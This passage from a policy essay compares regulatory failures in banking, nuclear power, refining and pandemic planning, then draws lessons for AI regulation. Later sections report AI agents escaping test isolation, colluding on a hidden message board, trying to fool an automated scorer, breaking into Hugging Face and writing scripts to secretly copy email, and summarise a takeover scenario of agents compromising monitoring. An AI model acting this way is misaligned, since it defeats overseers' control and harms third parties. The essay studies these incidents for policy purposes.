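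OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, comes closer to showing crowding out, because better injury figures probably led it to inspect refineries even less. American public health budgets are more consistent with neglect of both routine work and preparedness, because routine funding stagnated while preparedness funding fell.

In several cases, work on other serious risks drew attention away from a catastrophe, so cutting routine regulation would not have removed the distraction. The FSA's specialists in bank soundness were busy with Basel II, American nuclear engineers concentrated on large pipe breaks, and British officials suspended pandemic planning to prepare for a no-deal Brexit. Project Syndicate's *Financial History's False Lessons* similarly argues that financial crises often expose weaknesses in rules based on earlier crises.

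### Bank supervision in Ireland

Like Britain, Ireland combined consumer protection and bank soundness in one regulator. A 2003 law created the Financial Regulator within the central bank's legal structure. The head of consumer protection had a seat on the regulator's governing board by law, while the head of prudential supervision did not. In September 2008, after a property boom collapsed, the government had to guarantee the banks' debts.

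*The Irish Banking Crisis* (Honohan, Donovan and colleagues, 2010) examined the board's agendas and found that consumer protection did not take up most of the board's time over the period as a whole, even though this structure might seem certain to favour consumer work. The head of prudential supervision had no seat but attended every meeting by agreement. However, several board members thought that relatively minor issues may have displaced discussion of the whole financial system. Honohan led the investigation as governor of the central bank, but he took up that post only after the crisis.

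The regulator's staff grew from about 299 in 2004 to 369 in 2008, and prudential work received 61 of the roughly 70 extra people. Yet the department that supervised banks grew only from 46 to 48, while the assets of the institutions it supervised nearly doubled. Much of the growth went to insurance and reinsurance, which the regulator had recently taken on. The banking department also had 8.5 vacant posts in 2008, and filling them would have brought it back to about its 2004 share of total staff. It struggled to recruit experts mainly because they could earn more elsewhere.

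Honohan and his team doubted that more supervisors would have achieved much without stronger enforcement. In 2007, inspectors found that 28% of the commercial property loans approved at one large bank were exceptions to the bank's own lending policy, but they reported no high-priority problems. They were checking whether the bank had sound procedures, not whether its losses could make it insolvent.

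Consumer issues dominated the board's agenda in Britain but not in Ireland, and supervisors in both countries missed the danger. This kind of failure can therefore happen without consumer work crowding out other work, though crowding out may have made matters worse in Britain.

### Countries that faced the same shock

Comparing countries during the 2008 crisis partly avoids the selection problem, because the comparison includes countries whose banks survived. All the countries faced the same global shock under similar international capital rules, but their housing markets and types of banks differed.

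Canada came through the 2008 financial crisis well. After bank and trust company failures in the 1980s, it had created a dedicated prudential regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, while a different agency dealt with consumers. *Why the Canadian financial system did well during the 2008 credit crisis* (University of Toronto Press, 2018) attributes the outcome partly to the prudential regulator, and also to regular reviews of banking law since 1871 and differences in how Canadians financed their homes.

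*Why didn't Canada have a banking crisis in 2008* (Bordo, Redish and Rockoff, 2011) traces the difference between Canada and the United States to the nineteenth century. A few large Canadian banks came to control mortgage lending and investment banking, so one regulator could oversee the main sources of danger. In the United States, much of this activity developed outside ordinary banks, under several competing regulators. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Why Canada Didn't Have a Banking Crisis in 2008*, adds that Canada's banks were more robust because they were large and diversified. Canada had also avoided banking crises in 1907 and 1930, long before its modern regulator existed, which suggests that the structure of its banks mattered at least as much as the regulator's mandate.

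In 1998, Australia made separate regulators responsible for banks' financial soundness and their conduct. None of its large banks needed government capital in 2008, although the government guaranteed deposits and bank borrowing. But Australian house prices fell only slightly, and Chinese demand for minerals supported the economy. Australian banks did not face a property crash like Ireland's, so their record is weak evidence of how well they were supervised.

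The Netherlands adopted a similar split in the early 2000s, with the central bank responsible for soundness and another authority for conduct. In October 2008 the Dutch government still had to put capital into the bank ING and buy the Dutch operations of Fortis, one of the banks that had joined RBS in taking over ABN AMRO. Unlike the FSA, the Dutch authorities had the power to refuse that takeover, but they approved it.

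From 2000, Spain's central bank made banks build up reserves in good years against losses they had not yet suffered. A bank with €100bn of loans might lose 1% in an average year but only 0.2% a year during a boom. If it set aside €1bn a year and lost €0.2bn, it would have €5.6bn in reserve after seven years. That would cover a 5% loss in a crash but less than half of a 12% loss. Spain's reserves helped its banks absorb the first losses, but the property crash eventually overwhelmed many of its savings banks, and in 2012 the government asked other European countries for money to rescue them. Reserves based on average past losses may be far too small for a crash without a recent precedent.

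The Dutch rescues show that separate mandates do not guarantee that regulators will focus on the right danger. Such mandates could still help, since Canada and Australia avoided rescues while Britain and Ireland, with combined regulators, did not. But a comparison of so few countries cannot distinguish the effect of mandates from that of differences in banks and housing.

Separation can also create gaps. In *Statement by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury Mark Hoban MP*, Hoban, who was attacking the previous government's system, blamed Britain's failure partly on dividing responsibility for systemic risk among three institutions, so that nobody took responsibility. He also criticised the FSA for having too many duties. The two complaints are compatible, because a regulator can have too many duties and still leave a danger to someone else. Coglianese wrote in *The Regulatory Blame Game*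 (The Regulatory Review, 2012) that changing a structure helps only when the problem has a structural cause.

### Other explanations for the neglect

Some gaps arose because officials lacked legal authority, as when American law barred them from regulating private derivatives, but officials often had powers they did not use. Ireland's central bank governor could order inspections of banks and issue guidelines to the Financial Regulator, but did neither in the years before the crisis. The Federal Reserve took 14 years to use its authority to issue broad rules against abusive mortgages.

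The duty to promote an industry had a clearer effect. The Irish central bank had a statutory objective to develop financial services, and its regulatory staff spent time meeting prospective firms and advising their accountants and lawyers. Honohan and his team thought this drained resources but could not measure by how much. In the United States, according to the Cato Institute's reviewer, a 1995 law on deepwater royalties gave the offshore regulator a mission to increase leasing and revenue. In both cases, the mission that competed with safety was promotion or revenue, not the regulation of everyday harms.

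Industry influence is harder to distinguish from honest error. Irish regulators abandoned or never completed two measures that would have made bank directors more accountable, and they generally preferred persuasion to penalties. Pressure from banks could explain this, but so could a sincere belief that well-governed banks would control their own risks. Supervisors who knew less than the bankers would also have found it hard to challenge them.

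Mistaken beliefs are the best-supported explanation in banking. The Irish parliament's inquiry report, *Tuarascáil ón gComhchoiste Fiosrúcháin* (2016), found that until 2008 almost everyone accepted, without seriously testing the idea, that the property market would have a "soft landing". British supervisors held 511 meetings with RBS between January 2005 and October 2008, so they had many chances to question the bank. The IMF's economists were equally reassured, even though they had no consumer protection duties.

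False beliefs can also cause neglect that looks like crowding out. Officials who think the banks are safe have no reason to set aside time for bank soundness, so consumer complaints fill the agenda. Removing the complaints would free some time, but the officials might well spend it on another subject. The FSA's chairman wrote that a belief in stable markets had led the agency to rank bank soundness below fair treatment of customers.

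### The cases compared

In the verdicts below, only routine regulation counts as a cause of crowding out. "Evidence" refers to how well the sources support the verdict on cause. That support can be weak even when the neglect is well documented.

| Case | Crowding out | Shared neglect | Enabling | Evidence | Main reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British banks before 2008 | Partial | Partial | Late | Moderate | Consumer work filled the agenda, but officials also thought the banks were safe. |
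| Irish banks before 2008 | Little | Partial | Little | Moderate | Consumer issues did not dominate, and enforcement was weak. |
| US mortgages and banks | Little | Strong | Little | Strong | The Federal Reserve tolerated abusive loans that later damaged the banks. |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Little | Partial | Little | Moderate | Supervisors found serious problems but were slow to act. |
| US reactor safety before 1979 | Partial | Partial | Strong | Moderate | Compliance took attention, but regulators also funded the study that revealed neglected accidents. |
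| US nuclear security | Little | Partial | Partial | Weak | Safety features hindered saboteurs, and recent cuts affected both fields. |
| British pandemic planning | Little | Strong | Partial | Moderate | Another emergency displaced planning, while hospitals were already short of staff. |
| US pandemic preparedness | Little | Strong | Partial | Moderate | Budgets for routine work and preparedness both failed to keep up. |
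| US refinery inspection | Strong | Strong | Little | Strong | Injury rates directed inspections, but OSHA also lacked experts and enforced weakly. |
| US offshore drilling | Little | Partial | Little | Moderate | Revenue goals and political pressure weakened oversight. |
| Ebola in Nigeria | None found | None found | Strong | Moderate | Polio staff and systems quickly took on contact tracing. |
| US aviation | None found | Little | Strong | Moderate | Reports of minor errors revealed hazards, though the FAA ignored some of them. |
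| Large asteroids | None found | None found | Strong | Strong | Existing telescopes and a clear target made a cheap survey possible. |
| Dutch dikes after 1953 | None found | None found | Strong | Moderate | Existing engineering bodies and tide records supported a new safety standard. |

Refinery inspection is the only case with strong evidence that routine regulation crowded out work on catastrophic risk, and weak enforcement contributed there too. This doesn't mean crowding out is rare, because the totals depend on which cases were chosen. Several are in the table because a disaster exposed the neglect, and the enabling cases are there largely because the work succeeded.

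Carrigan's ratings of US agencies avoid this problem because they cover 144 agencies, whether or not they had a disaster. The Cato Institute's reviewer reports that regulators with several purposes scored 32% lower on average than others. But an agency can be rated well and still neglect a catastrophic risk, so a better test would follow many agencies before any disaster and record how many people worked on each tail risk as routine duties grew. Ireland's staffing figures come close to this, but they cover only five years at one regulator.

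## What do the cases suggest for AI policy?

The historical cases give little reason to hold back work on AI's present harms in favor of work on catastrophic risk. Refinery inspection is the only case where routine regulation clearly crowded out catastrophe prevention, and in several others it supplied people or data that helped. But the cases suggest that an AI agency can grow large and still neglect catastrophic risk unless it has staff, measures and powers meant for that risk. Governments differ widely in how much of each they have provided.

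### Who works on catastrophic AI risk in late 2026

The European Union has stronger legal powers over frontier developers than Britain or the American states. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them, and its fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models, which it classifies as having "systemic risk".

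Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a November report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and what they had changed in response.

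In the United States, the binding rules come mainly from states. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it.

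A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its original text barred states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its two sponsors published an outline that would allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, which may help that stricter version. But in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year.

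Britain relies on the AI Security Institute, a research body inside the science and technology department. The institute reports an annual budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, who test leading models before release. Its American counterpart receives about an eighth as much funding, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

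The institute depends on companies' cooperation. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, a committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a cabinet committee on AI and asked companies to be transparent, but 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* mentions no new power to make them hand over a model.

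### A general regulator, a dedicated body or an industry one

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue for a general agency. They think Congress has repeatedly applied old laws to new technologies instead of building a public body with technical and legal expertise. Rules for a few frontier companies would leave the surrounding markets in data, cloud computing and search unchanged. Their proposed agency would enforce safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect data.

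Such an agency would already have staff and legal powers when an emergency came, as Nigeria's polio programme did when Ebola arrived. But it would also have several missions, and Carrigan found that American agencies performed worse the more programmes they had to balance. For example, its competition staff might want more companies building frontier models, while its safety staff might want fewer to supervise.

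Finance offers some support for building this capacity early. In *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a working paper for the OECD, Paech and Cohen identify six problems that digital regulators share with financial ones, including that firms know more than their supervisors and that systemic risk is hard to recognise. The paper uses eighteen case studies, according to LSE's *Governing the digital economy demands a post-financial crisis scale of commitment* (2026). In a summary, Paech recommends that governments impose reporting duties before they need the information, let regulators act on forward-looking risk assessments, and prepare emergency procedures. He expects this to cost at least as much as the post-2008 reforms.

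Paech contrasts the chaotic response to Lehman Brothers with the more orderly handling of Silicon Valley Bank, for which authorities had prepared procedures. The comparison supports planning for emergencies, but it is weaker evidence about prevention, because the bank's supervisors had been slow to act before it failed. His recommendations also leave open whether catastrophic risk needs its own regulator.

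A second position is that a dedicated body should handle catastrophic risk. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator on Keith's panel, would leave fraud, deepfakes and children's online safety to the states and have the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Federal staff would have no routine cases to distract them, but they would also have little to show in a year without a disaster, which may make their jobs easier to cut. The White House pandemic office was empty within three years of opening, even though it had a narrow mandate and was established by statute.

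The choice matters less if people concerned with present harms and people concerned with catastrophe can agree on particular measures. Stix and Maas argued for such cooperation in 2021.

Others propose that the industry regulate itself. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a summary of a proposal published by Lawfare, describes how such a body might work. Each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by a government agency. The companies would fund the body, so it could pay market wages. It could also require safety tests before a model's release. A company that delays a release for safety loses customers to its rivals, but a rule that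 binds all of them removes much of that disadvantage.

David Victor, who sits on the advisory board of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), prefers the nuclear model. In the Los Angeles Times, he proposes that AI companies review one another's work, starting with a few large firms in the United States. He argues that industry has the best experts, and that review by people who don't know what to look for can be worse than none.

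Both models had a government regulator behind them. FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Even with that supervision, the advocacy group Better Markets, which Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately. INPO's members knew that the NRC could shut them down, and they shared the cost of one another's accidents. Victor concedes that the American government may have lost the ability to threaten AI companies credibly. An industry body could therefore supply expertise to a regulator but would be a poor substitute for one.

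### Whether concern about one risk reduces concern about another

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether talk of human extinction distracts the public from AI's present harms, as people who work on those harms sometimes complain. In three online experiments, about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits, and then reported how worried they were about each kind of risk. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms, which worried participants more throughout.

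This is good evidence against the complaint, but the experiments tested the reverse of the historical worry. At OSHA, attention to ordinary injuries drew inspectors away from explosions, whereas the experiments tested whether attention to catastrophe draws concern away from ordinary harms. They also measured opinion, which people don't have to ration. A survey respondent can tick "very worried" for both risks, but a committee with only one hearing a month has to choose between deepfakes and frontier models.

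Attention to present harms might even help efforts to govern catastrophic risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from a campaign group and its partners, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about harms such as job losses and damage to mental health raised concern about AI more than warnings of extinction did. Voters alarmed about jobs may support a stronger AI regulator, or they may be satisfied with a law on jobs, and a message test can't show which is more likely.

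The EU will soon provide better evidence, because it has postponed much of its routine AI regulation. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring will now apply from December 2027, and rules for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2028. If routine duties crowd out work on catastrophic risk, the AI Office is likely to have fewer people working on systemic risk, or to evaluate fewer models, after those dates. The effect on the Office may be small, because national authorities will share the enforcement. Researchers can record its staffing and evaluations now, before anyone knows whether a disaster will follow.

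### Five design choices

The historical cases offer support for several ways of designing an AI regulator, and a warning about each.

| Design choice | Supporting case | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| A separate legal mandate | Canada had a dedicated regulator for bank soundness and came through 2008 well. | Dutch authorities also had separate mandates, but approved the ruinous takeover of ABN AMRO. |
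| Protected staff | Britain moved its emergency planners from pandemic work to Brexit. | IMF economists were free to study financial crises and still missed the one in 2008. |
| Measures specific to catastrophe | BP's injury rate improved at Texas City while leaks increased. | An index of pandemic preparedness ranked Britain first for rapid response. |
| Precursor reporting | Pilots' reports of their own mistakes revealed hazards to other aircraft. | The FAA had reports of thousands of close encounters near Washington and did not act. |
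| A simple backstop rule | The leverage ratio identified weak large banks better than complex capital rules did. | It did worse among small American banks, which already had to meet a minimum ratio. |

A legal mandate would help most in Britain, where the AI Security Institute has expertise but cannot compel a company to provide a model. The wording of the powers also matters. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a draft bill that Anthropic shared privately with American lawmakers. The bill set such a strict standard for blocking a dangerous model that critics doubted any official would ever use the power. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the bill. Bank supervisors face a similar problem under rules that require them to show that harm is likely.

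The EU's AI Office shows why safety staff may need protection from reassignment. It has more than 140 employees, of whom over 40 work in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office has also drafted a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, and since 2 December 2026 it has shared responsibility for enforcing a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Complaints about those tools will have identifiable victims, as did the mis-selling scandals that occupied the FSA, and managers may be tempted to handle the complaints with people borrowed from the safety unit.

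A separate unit needs enough people too. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* That figure may be too high or too low, but comparing the unit's staffing with it is more useful than looking at the unit's share of the office. Recruitment may limit growth even if the money is available. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the safety unit still had no head in 2025.

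British money for AI safety is at risk for a different reason, because it shares a budget with more immediate needs. The latest Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but 10 Downing Street does not say how much each will receive. Shortly before Burnham's announcement, a cyberattack had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. Repeated attacks could easily divert most of the money from frontier testing, as planning for a no-deal Brexit took up the time of pandemic planners. A separate budget line for frontier testing would make any diversion visible.

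Catastrophic risk is harder to measure for AI than for a refinery, where inspectors can count leaks. Counting complaints about biased software doesn't measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The AI Security Institute runs more relevant tests, including how much models assist cyberattacks and how well people can control them. But it warned in a letter to Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A good test result for today's model is therefore only limited evidence about the next one.

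Outside auditors will have the same difficulty. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told Keith's panel that lawmakers first had to define what an AI audit would measure. He has an interest in delay, but staff at Texas City completed safety forms without doing the work, which supports his point. Uuk describes an open letter calling for the EU to independently check companies' claims about computing use and test results, which would make it harder for companies to comply only on paper.

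Precursor reporting is the easiest of the five to begin, since California already requires reports of critical incidents and the EU has opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models. The definition of an incident will determine how useful the reports are. If companies need to report only serious harm, officials won't hear about an agent that left its test environment and did no damage. To encourage reports of minor incidents, AI regulators could follow the FAA in not punishing honest mistakes, and reserve fines for concealment and recklessness.

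Someone must also analyze the incident reports together. If five companies each have two incidents a year caused by the same weakness, and each reports to a different authority, no authority sees more than two. An analyst with all ten would probably notice the pattern. The FAA's failure near Washington shows that collecting reports is not enough, so the law could require the agency that collects them to publish its analysis and reply to each warning.

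For AI, a backstop could be a ban on releasing any model above a certain size until an outside team has tested it. Officials could enforce that without resolving every dispute about a company's safety framework. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would be a simple way to define size, but it could soon be out of date. If the computing needed to reach a given capability halved each year, a model matching one that takes 10²⁶ operations today would need only an eighth as many in three years, and the rule would not cover it. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* describes a similar problem in banking, where Silicon Valley Bank was below the size threshold for the strictest supervision but its failure still endangered other banks. A regulator would need the power to add smaller models that showed dangerous capabilities in tests.

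Together, the cases support putting a protected team inside an agency with wider powers. The team would have its own budget and measures, but could still use the agency's lawyers, inspectors and access to companies. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is set up similarly, though its record is too short and mixed to prove that the arrangement works.

### Ethics, industry and national security

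Work on present harms does most to reduce catastrophic risk when it concerns the same companies and models. The AI Office's August requests went to general-purpose providers, with additional questions for those whose models carried systemic risk, so one legal process served both purposes. Rules on documentation and access to models could also serve both, just as American mortgage rules would have protected both borrowers and banks. A campaign against apps that make fake nude images is more like the FSA's work on fair sales. It is worthwhile but mostly involves different companies, and officials learn little about frontier models from it. Agencies should keep that work but give it separate staff.

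Having to promote the AI industry as well is a greater danger to work on catastrophic risk, judging by the offshore oil regulator and the Atomic Energy Commission. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to a department responsible for innovation, and Burnham's new cabinet committee has to unlock AI's opportunities as well as manage its risks. Ministers will have to weigh those opportunities against the risks, but the people who assess a model's danger don't also have to promote its use. Separating the two jobs won't protect the assessors from a government determined to favour growth, since even Britain's dedicated bank regulator now has a duty to support competitiveness.

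National-security work may help more. Safety features at nuclear plants also hindered saboteurs. Similarly, testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack helps guard against both criminals who misuse it and a model that acts without permission. Governments can also use security powers quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The government lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations that gave outsiders little chance to judge whether the danger had passed.

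Secrecy is the main drawback of relying on security agencies. Nuclear security received less independent scrutiny than nuclear safety, and a design basis threat can focus attention on a chosen set of attackers. An AI body run mainly by security officials might concentrate on hostile states and criminals and think less about models that their own developers fail to control. Independent experts with security clearance could review the body's tests and ask what it had left out.

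Security issues also compete for legislators' time. In November 2026, the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Meanwhile, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI because it might take over part of their work. Such a panel could hold more hearings on frontier AI, but the committees that handle commerce, defence and consumer protection would lose some authority.

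## Which differences between AI and these cases limit the lessons?

Some lessons from reactors, banks and refineries depend on features that AI lacks. A reactor stays where its owner built it and behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present, whereas a frontier AI model is software that its developer can copy or retrain within weeks, and it may behave differently when tested.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Researchers in this field regularly acknowledge the differences between the two technologies. AI is software, develops faster and is harder to monitor. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, while the bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt about the dangers of the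 atomic bomb.

Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because many of its uses don't require close similarity. People can use it, for example, to warn against approaches that failed or to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Some researchers want governments to restrict advanced chips, a scarce physical input, much as they restrict uranium. These researchers concede that chips are harder to detect and that releasing a trained model has no nuclear parallel.

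This defence makes the analogy hard to fault, because Hatz also counts finding that a nuclear policy won't work for AI as a useful lesson. Her review covers only works that set out to draw such lessons, so we can't tell from it how often the comparison misleads. Asking which lessons each difference affects is more informative.

### Powers that AI regulators lack

Banks and reactors needed licences, and their regulators had inspectors and legal powers. When those regulators failed, they had often used their powers on the wrong danger or not at all. Most governments have few comparable powers over frontier AI developers, so a lack of authority may limit AI regulation more than a lack of attention to catastrophic risk. If so, cutting back work on present harms would do little to reduce that risk.

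An investigation in 2026 illustrates the effects of this shortage. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. Unlike the federal investigators at Texas City, who did not need an invitation from BP, they needed one from OpenAI. They had six days on OpenAI's premises, and the company could redact non-public information from their report. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

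OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems, according to Inc. Russia. One of the groups can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold sensitive material.

Older laws may fill part of the gap. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition law, citing at least 80 incidents and asking the court to order changes to how the company tests its models. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that even voluntary AI standards can carry legal force, because American courts may find a company negligent even if it followed common practice. In a 1932 case, a court held that a tugboat should have had a working radio receiver, although many tugboats lacked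 one. But that ruling came after the cargo was lost, and courts have no permanent inspectors.

Regulators' weak authority therefore makes crowding out a less likely explanation for neglect of AI risk, and it strengthens the case for giving them legal powers. Those powers would not solve the problem alone, since Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had ample powers and used them too slowly.

### Slow rules and fast growth

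METR estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long a person would take. It updated its figures on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information, says the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the trend continued for two years, a model could finish tasks that take a person about 100 working weeks.

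An AI rule that took as long to develop as some banking and nuclear rules would apply to models very different from the ones regulators had studied. The first two international agreements on bank capital were 16 years apart, and RBS adopted the second more than three years after it was published. American nuclear regulators took 13 years to turn a finding about power loss into a rule.

METR's trend in the length of tasks AI models can complete may overstate what they can do in ordinary work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress was strongest where software can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that, according to internal data from OpenAI and Google, models complete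 much shorter tasks in real work, and that OpenAI's figures grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Even so, if task length doubled only once a year, it would be eight times as long after three years.

The computing power used to train AI models has also grown quickly. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, cite estimates of four- to five-fold growth a year from 2010 to 2024. They recommend acting early on incomplete information, because by the time officials understand a danger, it may be too late to contain it. Border closures in a pandemic likewise work best before the disease has spread.

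Early rules may target the wrong danger, as Britain's influenza plan did. Kolt and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should keep revising the rules, and note that the EU's AI Act allows this for some provisions. They add that the main AI frameworks don't specify what new information would lead to a change. Legislators could fix this by listing in advance the test results or incidents that would require a review.

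Speed is therefore a reason to rely less on detailed or fixed rules and to prepare emergency powers in advance. Some oversight also has to work within hours. More than 50 of OpenAI's agents found an unauthorised message board within hours of its first message, so a yearly inspection would have come too late to help. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause any activity that triggers the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

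### Precursors without a catastrophe

Bank regulators could study earlier crises, and nuclear engineers had failure data on valves and pumps. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, but it has produced many smaller failures that may be precursors to one.

The Hugging Face breach is the best-documented incident. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

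These incidents strengthen the lesson about precursor reporting. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the company's teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. The warnings after Davis-Besse failed in a similar way. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but that estimate may be generous because the company has improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

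The breach shows that agents can escape isolation, cooperate without being instructed to, and attack a third party even after noting in their reasoning that this was outside their task. It is much weaker evidence of how close they came to a catastrophe. The agents ran with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI later found that its normal product settings could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely. Some incidents at other companies had more ordinary causes. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at a security firm, describes cases in which a configuration error left a route to the internet open while the model's instructions described a simulation.

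Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, takes a much more alarming view in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover. She thinks that within six months, leading agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They might then compromise the company's monitoring, recruit newer models and gain power as people delegate more work to them. One reader replied that most of the takeover routes he could think of would not be available that soon.

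The engineer who wrote the Davis-Besse memo could specify that a worse accident would happen if the same valve stuck at full power. Nobody can yet measure the probabilities of the steps in Cotra's scenario. If there were 80 incidents a year like those in the California lawsuit, and each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.08 a year. With a 1-in-a-million chance, it would be 0.00008. A year without a catastrophe would be 92% likely in the first case and almost certain in the second, so observing one would do little to show which probability is right.

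There is no agreed count of AI incidents. METR has documented 44, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, while Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that companies and researchers were looking into tens of thousands. The two figures probably cover different kinds of event. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let outsiders lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

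The cause can also be hard to find. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email, though it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the company suspected, but was not sure, that the cause was training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions.

Alarm about AI can also lead people to mistake ordinary failures for precursors of catastrophe. When several American companies and the Federal Aviation Administration suffered computer failures in November, the homeland security secretary repeated a suggestion that "superintelligence" might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports no evidence of malicious AI, and the explanations included a router installation and a software bug.

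### Insurance without a loss record

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) adapts nuclear liability to AI, taking the limited record into account. The proposal would make frontier developers alone liable for catastrophic events, regardless of fault, up to a fixed limit, and would require them to carry insurance.

Trout's reasons for each part apply to AI as well as to reactors. Developers can do the most to prevent harm. Compulsory insurance makes them pay for risks that exceed their assets. The most successful developers may also be those that most underestimate the danger, and insurance corrects for this because a premium turns an uncertain future loss into a definite present cost. Viscusi and Zeckhauser wanted unlimited liability for oil companies, but Trout thinks insurers will offer affordable cover only if there is a cap. Trout also thinks a cap far above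 $200 billion would probably reduce development without making developers more careful.

Nuclear accidents are too rare for insurers to calculate premiums from past losses, so they model possible causes and inspect plants. Because American reactor owners buy their third-party liability insurance from a single pool, the insurers can pay for safety work without helping a competing insurer. Trout expects AI insurers to behave similarly.

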